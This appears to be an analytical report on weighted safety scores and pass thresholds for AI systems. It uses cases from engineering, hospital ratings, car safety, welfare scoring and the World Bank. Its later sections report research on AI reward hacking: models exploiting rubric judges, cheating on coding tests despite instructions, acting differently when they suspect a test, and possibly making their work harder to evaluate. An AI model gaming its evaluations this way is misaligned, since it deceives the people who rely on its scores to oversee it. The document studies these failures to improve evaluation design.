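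In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but an F of 6.5 and a t of 0.97 raise the final score to 7.1, just inside the "High" band that starts at 7.0. If the assessor rated autonomy as absent instead of partial, F would drop to 6 and the final score to 6.7, which is "Medium".

The safeguard factor has a larger effect. The highest possible score before safeguards is 10, and strong safeguards multiply it by 0.67, giving 6.7. So an assessor who accepts the safeguards as strong takes any flaw, however severe, out of the "High" band. With a factor of 0.70, the worst flaws would score 7.0 and stay in that band. OWASP says its designers chose 0.67 by consensus and calls the value provisional.

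OWASP took the severity bands for AIVSS from CVSS for consistency, although it warns that the two systems' scores aren't directly comparable. Of its ten worked examples, three are "Critical" by their CVSS scores and seven by their AIVSS scores. OWASP also tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are "Critical". Yet it considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because a boundary lies between them. That advice is odd, since half a step on one factor can move a flaw across the boundary.

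OWASP recommends that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to class each system as high, moderate or low risk, instead of basing release on the scores alone. The risk class then determines how much review the system needs before deployment.

### Multiplying ratings in engineering

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the car industry since the late 1960s. They list the ways in which a product or process could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 on severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), where a 10 for detection means that the tests will probably miss the problem. The risk priority number is

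RPN = S × O × D

and a common rule required action at 100 or more. Under this rule, a failure with the highest severity and ratings of 10, 3 and 3 needs no action, because its number is 90. A moderate failure with three 5s does, with 125.

This happens because low ratings are good in FMEA. Multiplying three ratings ranks failures in the same order as taking their geometric mean, the rule that penalised the invented system Q for its 44. That rule gives low ratings more influence, and in FMEA those are the best ratings. Adding the ratings would have put 10, 3 and 3 ahead, by 16 to 15. Multiplying scores for dangerous capabilities would be the same mistake, since a high score is bad there too.

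The ratings are also only positions on a scale. If each step stands for a several-fold increase in frequency or damage, adding the ratings would come closer to expected harm than multiplying them. Very different combinations of ratings can also have the same product, a problem raised in the slides on the new handbook from AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car industry bodies. There are 21 ways to get 80, including a severity of 1 with ratings of 8 and 10, and a severity of 10 with ratings of 2 and 4.

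The industry took ten years to stop using the number. In 2009 the engineering society SAE played down the threshold in its FMEA standard, and AIAG's *MFMEA-2:2012* (2012), a manual for machinery, advised against using thresholds on the number. The joint 2019 handbook replaced the number with a table of "action priorities" (VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). The table assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority, with the most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, engineers must act or document why the existing controls are acceptable (Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*).

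| Severity, occurrence, detection | RPN | Action required at 100? | Priority in the 2019 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 3 | 90 | No | Low |
| 10, 4, 2 | 80 | No | High |
| 10, 4, 3 | 120 | Yes | High |
| 5, 5, 5 | 125 | Yes | Low |

The table corrects the order of the second and fourth rows, but the first failure still gets a low priority. The experts gave severity more weight but kept sharp boundaries, so raising the first failure's occurrence rating by one step moves it from low to high, skipping medium. The table also doesn't necessarily change the amount of work. In a simulation of 10,000 combinations, acting on every high and medium priority required as many actions as using the old threshold of 100.

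### Hospital stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the US government's health insurance programmes, have given hospitals one to five stars since 2016. Under the method introduced in 2021, the score is

S = 0.22 × (mortality + safety + readmission + patient experience) + 0.12 × timely care

CMS standardises each of the 49 measures behind these five domains. An algorithm then groups hospitals with similar scores into five clusters, one for each star rating. No fixed score guarantees four stars, because the boundaries depend on how other hospitals score.

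The original method used a statistical model to derive some of the weights from the data. *2021 Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (Steele, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2018, otherwise harmless events in the method changed the ratings of many hospitals, and the criticism that followed led to the reform. When CMS published the first ratings under the new method, 50% of hospitals kept their rating and 45% moved by one star, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS star ratings are out*. New data and changes to the list of measures account for part of the movement. One hospital wrote to CMS that it had dropped from four stars to three although its own percentages hadn't changed. CMS cited the refreshed data and the changed measures, among other reasons, in a reply published by the Quality Reporting Center.

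Barclay and colleagues kept the data the same and varied three choices in the scoring method. Using equal weights had the smallest effect, and the choice of scale had the largest. For example, the average patient spent 151 minutes in the emergency department. Standardisation gives a hospital with that result a 0 on a scale from −3 to +3. The same hospital scores 99 out of 100 on a scale based on what is good for patients, where anything under 120 minutes gets full marks.

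A gate has only one boundary, so the last column, calculated from the published tables, shows how many hospitals would cross a line between three and four stars.

| Change to the 2021 method | Different number of stars | Cross the four-star line |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standards for each measure instead of comparison with the average | 55.4% | 25% |
| Measures regrouped by how they correlate | 31.9% | 11% |
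| Equal weights for the five domains | 24.5% | 9% |
| All three varied at once, average of 10,000 draws | 51.8% | 23% |

With a single cutoff, fewer than half as many results change, but nearly a quarter of hospitals would still fall on the other side of it under another reasonable method. Of the hospitals with four or five stars, 21% would lose that status in an average draw. Larger changes are rarer. Only about 8% of five-star hospitals would drop to three stars or fewer, so a large difference in stars is probably meaningful.

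CMS has since limited how far good results elsewhere can make up for poor safety. From 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four stars, and in later years it will automatically lose a star (CMS (2025)). The cap applies after the clustering, according to RISE's *CMS drops 2026 OPPS Proposed Rule*. Based on 2024 data, the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 out of 2,847 hospitals, all of which had five stars despite poor safety results, and the automatic deduction would have lowered the ratings of 459, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. Because the limit is relative, a quarter of hospitals will always be below it, however safe they all become.

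Unlike patients, who can ignore a hospital's stars, health insurers have to pay attention to the separate star ratings that CMS gives private Medicare plans, because their bonuses depend on them. In April 2026, CMS dropped almost a dozen measures from that scheme and brought back an older, more generous bonus system. *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the changes are worth more than $18 billion to insurers over ten years. With that much money at stake, the choice of measures is unlikely to keep depending on statistics alone.

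### Minimums in car safety ratings

Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, introduced an overall rating in 2009. The rating weighted adult occupant protection at 50%, child occupant and pedestrian protection at 20% each, and safety technology at 10%. Each star level required a minimum weighted total and a minimum result in each of the four areas. Euro NCAP has since changed the weights and raised the minimums, and in 2026 it reorganised the areas.

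The Fiat Punto shows the effect of the minimums. It got five stars for protecting adults in 2005, under the older rating. Fiat was still selling much the same car in 2017, when Euro NCAP retested it and gave it no stars. It scored 51% for adults, 43% for children, 52% for pedestrians and 0% for safety technology. The average is 36.5%, but a 0% in one area rules out even one star. The requirements had become much stricter since 2005. Euro NCAP publishes them in advance and marks each rating with its year, so buyers can at least see which standard a car met.

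The ratings also have some support from real accidents. In 2010 the Swedish researchers Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall compared the ratings with police crash reports and found a much lower risk of death in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

### What carries over to AI systems

The case for minimums applies easily to AI safety gates because it rests on arithmetic, not on anything specific to cars or hospitals. Experience with FMEA also shows that replacing a formula with a table does not guarantee that the worst cases get attention, so designers of these gates should test a new rule on the cases where the old one failed.

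Cut-offs also tend to stay in use after the formulas they were made for are replaced, as the 4.0 cut-off has in card security. The same could easily happen with an AI gate. Once contracts and regulations refer to a score of 80, the score's developer has a strong reason to keep that number when the tests change, even if 80 no longer means the same thing.

The methods these fields used to find and fix their mistakes are much harder to transfer to AI. CMS could work out that a safety cap would affect 14 hospitals because it had results for 2,847. A regulator with results for 20 advanced AI models could easily find that a proposed floor affects none of them, and learn little about the next 20. Car models stay on sale for years, which gives researchers time to collect accident reports, but AI developers replace their models within months, often before anybody could connect a test score with what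 happened after release.

There are almost no cases of catastrophic misuse to check a score against. Experts could still rank combinations of results, as they did for CVSS 4.0, but the CVSS experts had seen many software flaws and their consequences, while a panel on AI-assisted bioweapons would be ranking events that haven't happened. Everyday errors are closer to the hospital case, because a company whose chatbot answers thousands of customers a week can compare its composite score with complaints and refunds, and change the weights if the two don't match.

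## What do developers do when they know the formula, and does hiding it help?

Developers who know the formula can work on whatever raises the composite score most easily, which may not be where the danger is. When officials in Colombia learned how the government scored poverty, scores began to cluster just on the eligible side of the cut-off. Keeping a formula secret is a weak defence, because outsiders can often work it out, and those who guess wrong may fail unfairly. The case for keeping the test questions private is stronger.

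### The cheapest way to pass

In a linear score, each dollar spent on indicator i adds

wᵢ × gᵢ

points to the composite score, where wᵢ is the weight and gᵢ is the number of points on that indicator that a dollar buys. A developer that wants the most score for its money starts with the indicator where this product is highest.

At a gate, the developer can also stop once it reaches the threshold. Hardt and colleagues proposed the standard model of this behavior in 2016, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) explains it using loan applicants. Applicants who already pass change nothing. Those for whom passing is worth more than the effort make the change that takes the least effort, which puts them right at the threshold. The rest don't try.

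The invented system R is in that second group. It scores 79 points and needs 80, so with equal weights, four more points on any one indicator would be enough to pass. The costs in the table are also invented.

| Indicator | R's result | Cost of one point | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 70 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Cyber misuse | 72 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Honesty | 88 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
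| Conduct as an agent | 86 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The developer raises honesty from 88 to 92, and R passes with the same 70 on biological misuse as before.

Giving biological misuse a larger weight may not lead the developer to improve it. If that indicator gets 40% and the others 20% each, R's score drops to 77.2. The cheapest way to reach 80 is then to raise honesty to 100 and conduct to 88, for $160,000. The developer pays four times as much, and biological misuse stays at 70. Because a point on biological misuse costs five times as much as a point on honesty, its weight would have to be more than five times honesty's before the developer would spend money on it first. A designer who sets weights by importance alone therefore has little control over which indicators the developer improves.

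The example assumes that every point on an indicator takes the same effort to gain. If the last few points before 100 are much harder, the developer will spread its effort more evenly across the indicators, but it will still put none into anything the formula leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees with several tasks, who neglect whatever doesn't affect their pay.

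### When a score draws real improvement

R may have gained its four extra points because it really lies less, or only because it learned the style of the test questions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, study when a scoring rule can make real work a better choice than gaming.

Suppose, for example, that a gate uses two honesty tests, A and B. A week spent making the model more honest adds 2 points on both tests, while a week spent tuning it to the format of one test adds 3 points on that test and none on the other. With equal weights, making the model more honest raises the composite score by 2 points, and tuning raises it by 1.5. If test A has 80% of the weight, tuning to A raises the score by 2.4 points, which is more than the 2 points from making the model more honest.

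More generally, let real work add a points on test A and b on test B, while tuning adds p on A alone or q on B alone. Some set of weights makes real work at least as good as tuning if, and only if,

a/p + b/q ≥ 1

The best weights make tuning to A and tuning to B raise the composite equally fast. In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33, and any weight on A from one third to two thirds works. If tuning added 5 points a week instead of 3, the sum would be 0.8, and no weights could make real work the better choice. A third test of the same kind would raise the sum to 1.2. Adding tests of the same hazard can therefore make real work a better choice than gaming, provided that tuning to one test doesn't help with the others.

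*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that people in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model always try to raise their score, while somebody facing a pass mark only needs to pass. So even a well-designed gate gives a developer no reason to make an AI system more honest once the system is safely over the threshold.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using a weighted average of answers about their housing, utilities, education and household. Urban families qualified for subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less. Municipalities interviewed the families and processed their answers with a program from the central government. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation that it also handed out as a pamphlet.

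*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the scores of about 18 million people. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and this gap grew until 2003. The gap does not appear when the same formula is applied to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score.

Most of the manipulation seems to have happened in the answers, since the recorded scores usually matched the formula's results. In some places the same set of answers appeared repeatedly. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after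 1997.

The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the explanation that politicians traded eligibility for votes. There is weaker evidence that the jump was smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of roughly 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

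The timing makes the pamphlet a likely cause, but people were also learning around the same time that the score mattered, after many had at first thought that an interview was enough to qualify. Officials with the program could presumably also have found a passing set of answers by trial and error. The larger weakness was that the people who recorded the answers could gain from the result, as can an AI developer that runs its own safety tests.

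### The World Bank's ranking of countries

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business. According to *Doing Business*, a review by outside economists (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), the bank put 41 measures on a min-max scale, averaged them into ten indicators with equal weights, and averaged those into a total.

Governments set targets for their place in the ranking. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, written by the Bank's own evaluators, describes a 2012 decree that ordered the Russian government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India and Morocco aimed for the top 50. The Bank often sent governments a memo listing the changes that would raise their scores. The evaluators read ten of these memos and found many useful recommendations,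 but the memos rarely drew on anything other than the index.

Some of the effort led to real improvement. Several countries set up agencies to raise their scores and later used those agencies for reforms that the index didn't measure. But after one country thoroughly simplified its procedure for construction permits, businesses there reported that they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe. The index covered the rules on paper. Alfaro and colleagues cite a comparison in which its figures for the time needed to start a business had almost no correlation with what firms reported in surveys. They also describe countries that reportedly adjusted minor technicalities to move up with little effort.

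*External review finds deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings* reports that the panel had heard of "multiple cases" in which other governments tried to change the data by pressing the lawyers and accountants who supplied the answers.

The best-documented case happened inside the Bank. In October 2017 the finished report had China in 85th place, down from 78th, while the Bank's leaders were negotiating with member countries over new capital. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, a law firm's inquiry for the Bank's board, describe what happened next:

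1. Staff calculated that adding Hong Kong's data would put China in 70th place. Management dropped the idea for political reasons.
2. They considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average. This would have raised other countries too.
3. They looked for data points about which there could be some "reasonable question", and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly one point and it returned to 78th place.

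The staff wanted a particular answer and looked for a fragile result they could change to get it. One of their changes concerned a Chinese law on which experts disagreed, and they chose it partly because they could defend it. The same recalculations that measure how fragile a score is can also show an insider which judgement to change.

The inquiry concluded that pressure from the Bank's leadership, including its then chief executive Kristalina Georgieva, led to the changes. *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021) reports that Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021.

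Neither review recommended hiding the method. Alfaro and colleagues advised the Bank to drop the total and the ranking, keep the separate indicators, and publish anonymised answers so that others could repeat the calculations. Machen and colleagues suggested keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final, and having outsiders audit the data regularly. The Independent Evaluation Group concluded that the Bank's projects should avoid using such indicators as explicit targets.

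### How many tests would a developer have to game?

AI developers can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard. It assumes that the model then gets full marks on those datasets and that its other results don't change.

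With an arithmetic mean, the best strategy is simple. The developer sorts the datasets by how much the model could gain on each, and trains on the largest gains first until

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × (leader's mean − model's mean)

where m is the number of datasets and G₁ is the largest possible gain. This is the same rule that R's developer followed, with equal weights and the same cost for every dataset.

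The researchers applied this to BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) and MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models). The table shows the number of datasets needed for the median model.

| Way of combining the results | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on a dataset, averaged over all datasets. It is hard to game because a huge gain on one dataset counts no more than a gain just large enough to beat every other model on it. Models near the top need less help to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place with five subjects or fewer under the arithmetic mean, and 5% could under the mean win rate. These shares are uncertain because there are only 22 models.

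Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions favour the developer. Leaked data may raise a score only partly, and it can make a model worse at other tasks. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the rules than for estimating how much cheating it would take in practice.

They also don't carry over directly to a gate. A model has to beat the best competitor to top a leaderboard, but it only has to reach the threshold to pass a gate. Suppose a model averages 76 on 24 tasks and scores 40 on two of them. If training on those two adds 60 points to each, the average rises by 5 and the model passes a threshold of 80. To beat a leader with an average of 90, it would need more than 336 additional points, which takes at least six tasks even if each adds 60. Every developer can also pass a gate by gaming, whereas only one can top a leaderboard. And the mean win rate depends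 on which other models take part, so using it at a gate would bring back the problem that a model's pass can change when a competitor joins.

Gordienko and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that documents systematic gaming of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers. Developers can game any noisy score, even without the test data, by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing the best result. If a developer tests ten versions of R, all with a true score of 79, on 100 questions per indicator, the best of them will score about 82 on average. The chance that at least one passes is about 97%, although none of them is any safer than R. Allowing unlimited private attempts therefore effectively lowers the gate's threshold.

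### What a secret formula costs

A linear formula is easy to work out even if the evaluator keeps it secret. With four indicators, only three weights have to be found, because all four add up to 100%. Anyone who knows the four results and the exact composite score for each of P, Q and R can calculate the weights. It takes longer if the evaluator reveals only whether each system passed. In Germany, volunteers collected data from the public to try to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA, whose scores affect millions of people.

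Imperfect guesses can do harm as well. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a published rule

and show that small mistakes about the rule can lead to many wrong decisions. The reason is that someone who expects gaming raises the threshold to allow for it. Suppose a regulator wants to pass systems with a true score of 80 or more. It knows that developers will pay to add up to 5 points of polish, so it sets the threshold at 85. If the threshold is public, a system with a true 80 gets its 5 points and passes, while a 79 fails, as intended.

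If the threshold of 85 is secret and developers believe it is 83, a developer whose system has a true score of 82 adds only one point, and one whose system has a true score of 84 adds nothing, thinking it has already passed. Both systems fail, as does every other system with a true score from 80 up to 85, although the developers were only two points off. If they believe the threshold is 87, systems with true scores between 80 and 82 fail because their developers think 87 is out of reach.

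Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper to test the effect of keeping a decision rule secret. Each simulated applicant learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small and by about 4 when they contained 4,096 results. When applicants had seen few examples, roughly half of the qualified ones who would have passed under a published rule failed under the secret one. Applicants with few connections did worst. Hiding the formula for an AI safety gate would probably favour large developers, which have more past results to learn from and can hire former evaluators.

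This evidence is limited because the applicants' reactions were simulated, and who was qualified was judged by the platform's own risk scores instead of actual repayment. The price of opacity can also be negative, which means secrecy improves the decisions. The result is mainly a concern for a gatekeeper who has already raised the bar to allow for gaming and then hides it.

Colombia's government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating that version as well. They don't say whether there was less manipulation than before.

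A secret formula also makes errors hard to find. The mismatched totals in the Composite Reliability Score, for example, are visible only because its components are public. A developer that fails under a secret formula can't tell which part of its system to fix, or show that the evaluator made a mistake. Outsiders can't check whether the evaluator changed the weights after seeing the results. Publishing the formula isn't enough to expose manipulation, though, because an evaluator can change the data instead, as World Bank staff did.

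### A field experiment in Kenya

Another approach is to publish a rule built to withstand gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tried this in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app recorded how participants used their phones, much as some lenders there do to decide who gets credit.

The researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls, to find out how hard each was to fake. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and text messages were easier than calls. Complicated patterns, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to fake than simple averages. The researchers then built rules that took these differences into account.

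Next they offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income, and varied how much each person knew about the rule it used. Telling people the rule reduced accuracy by 23% on average for standard rules, but by only about 8% for rules designed to withstand gaming.

The two studies seem to disagree, since disclosure reduced accuracy in Kenya and secrecy reduced it in the loan simulations. The loan rule's threshold had been raised on the assumption that everyone knew it, so the rule was less accurate when it was secret. The Kenyan rules instead relied more on behaviour that is hard to fake. The Kenyan study is the better guide to how people react, because it involved real people earning real money. It suggests that disclosure reduces accuracy, but that good design can prevent most of the loss.

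An evaluator could likewise estimate how hard each test in an AI gate is to game by asking a team to raise its score without making the system safer. But giving easily gamed tests less weight could be dangerous. If the test for biological misuse were the easiest to fake, a lower weight would make it easier for other results to offset a real failure there, so the right response would be a better test.

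### Hiding the questions instead of the formula

An evaluator can publish the indicators, weights and threshold but keep the questions private. Developers then know the standard and can dispute it, but they can't train a model on the answers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, keeps its questions private for this reason. The company also runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In one that ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Competitions like this supply new attacks, so a developer gains less from learning to block only the old ones.

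Private questions may not stay private. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service sends the questions to the developer's computers, and each reuse gives the developer another chance to collect them. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Replacing the questions regularly helps, but a new set may be slightly harder or easier, which is enough to reverse a close result like P's.

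Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Researchers found many of the faults in the eight cybersecurity benchmarks described earlier because they could run the tests themselves. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor see the current questions and by publishing questions it no longer uses.

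## What do AI systems do when they can see how they are scored?

Models trained on a weighted score often keep raising it after their work starts to get worse. Some also look for the scoring rule while they work, and some behave better when they suspect they are being tested, though the evidence on that is mixed. These findings are only indirect evidence about safety gates, because none of the experiments below used a composite safety score with a pass mark.

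### Three ways a formula reaches a model

A developer can train a model on the score. The model can also read the scoring rule during a task, for example in the code that grades it, or infer from the situation that it is being tested and guess what the test rewards.

In each case, a weighted sum with a known threshold provides a target. Training on the score tends to raise the components that are easiest to raise, just as R's developer raised the easiest ones in the previous section, and the developer can stop once the total reaches the threshold. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that the formula exists.

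A model that can read the scoring formula can work out the easiest way to pass. Even without the weights, a model can raise its score by behaving better when a task looks to it like a test. Suppose R averages 79 on tasks that don't look like tests and scores five points higher on every indicator on tasks that do. If a quarter of the evaluation's tasks look like tests, R's score rises to 80.25 and it passes.

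### Training on a weighted list of criteria

The closest experimental analogue of a composite score is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for judging an answer. A language model acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. This is the weighted arithmetic mean from the first section, with results that can only be 0 or 1. In the usual training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A criterion that every answer meets therefore has an effective weight of zero.

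Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A gate that required 72% from the training judge would have rejected the model at step 240 and passed a later version that the stronger judge scored lower. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

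A judge that is always equally generous can't produce this pattern, because its score would run parallel to the other score. But the stronger judge is also a language model, and its errors could change as the answers change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the judge. This let them reproduce reward hacking reliably and identify when it began.

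Gaps in the rubric are part of the problem too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated them from the judge's mistakes. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three rejected.

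| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger judge helped a lot, but it couldn't make up for the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three frontier models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They judged the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

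The weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. The gain added about 13.4 points on a 100-point scale and the loss removed about 0.2, so the composite rose by about 13 points. With equal weights for the two groups, it would still have risen by more than 6 points. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain the model with other weights. Their explanation would also apply to safety tests, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it can go wrong.

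Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion was rewarded every time. When they left out about half the criteria, the average score from the stronger judge late in the science run was 57.4%, up from 50.4% without the change. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

### A composite built from three features

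One experiment used a formula that looks much like a composite index. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with the reward

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

They standardised each feature against the untrained model's answers and capped it at three standard deviations. Correctness was not part of the reward. They then took 320 new questions and compared the model's answers from before and after training.

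| Feature | Weight | Average before | Average after | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Legal terms | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Length in words | 0.3 | 107 | 193 | 1.84 |

The feature with the smallest weight changed the most and the one with the largest weight changed the least, presumably because adding words is easier to learn than adding citations.

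The share of correct answers fell from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. The researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last, so the longer responses were often cut off before reaching it. They can't tell how much of the fall would remain with a higher limit. When the trained model did answer, it was right about 66% of the time, so it may not have become worse at law, though that figure is based on only about 35 answers.

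Few designers of a safety gate would leave correctness out altogether, but every gate leaves something out.

### Why the score can't reveal the problem

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesise that compression causes reward hacking. In their account, a single score gives the same reward to behaviours that differ in important ways, and training settles on whichever is easiest.

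Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide a proof for a simpler case, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. If it accepts a share p of the answers, and a share q of those are wrong, the share of answers that are both accepted and correct is

p × (1 − q)

Suppose training raises p, the share of answers the checker accepts, from 60% to 80%, while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 10% to 40%. Correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of the total, although the reward goes up by a third. The training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so studying it can't show whether any are wrong. Finding out requires checking a sample of accepted answers by other means. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but allowing for that error would hardly make the record more informative.

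### The finite-evaluation model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some reward hacking is unavoidable. They build on Holmström and Milgrom's work on employees with several tasks, and make five assumptions:

1. The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation measures fewer dimensions than matter.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
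4. The agent has limited effort to spend.
5. Some pairs of tools that an agent can combine add a new dimension of quality.

They also assume that each extra unit of effort on a dimension improves it less than the one before. The agent then divides its effort as if dimension i had the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

Here wᵢ is the true importance of dimension i, and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation. λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent. The main result is that dimensions outside the evaluation get less effort than they should, and total quality is lower than it could be.

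Suppose four dimensions are equally important, but the evaluation measures only three, with equal weights. If λ is 0.5 and quality is the square root of effort, the unmeasured dimension gets 6% of the effort instead of the ideal 25%, and its quality falls by half. The composite score, which averages the three measured dimensions, rises by 12%, while the average of all four falls by 4%.

Some of Wang and Huang's further claims are weaker. They state that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its weight in the evaluation exceeds its true importance. That fails if the evaluation overrates another dimension even more, because the agent has limited effort to divide. They also argue that an evaluation that produces a single score measures only one dimension. But a weighted sum, such as their own formula, rewards every indicator in it, although the total doesn't show which indicators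 the points came from.

The fifth assumption leads to a second result, about agents with many tools. If every pair of tools matters, an agent with 10 tools has 55 dimensions and an agent with 100 tools has 5,050. Five tests per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 10% for 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks, but they don't prove their conclusion that the distortion grows without limit as it does. With 100 equally important dimensions, the same square roots and λ, and true weights on whatever is measured, an evaluation of 50 dimensions lowers total quality by 5%. An evaluation of one dimension lowers it by only 0.5%, because it hardly affects where the effort goes.

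The paper labels two other claims as conjectures. One is that an agent above some level of capability would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The other is that making such an agent more capable could leave the people it works for worse off. Both need the additional assumption that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, and their proofs are incomplete.

### When the rule is within reach

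Training gradually shapes a model around a formula, but a capable agent may also exploit the scoring rule during a single task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an experiment that METR published in June 2025. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the model was told not to cheat, 70% when it was told not to reward hack, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. All the figures are multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences may well be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

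Rates from 2026 vary widely. Rogero reports these among others:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of a coding test.
- The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another coding test. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions were ones the agent had looked up instead of working them out.
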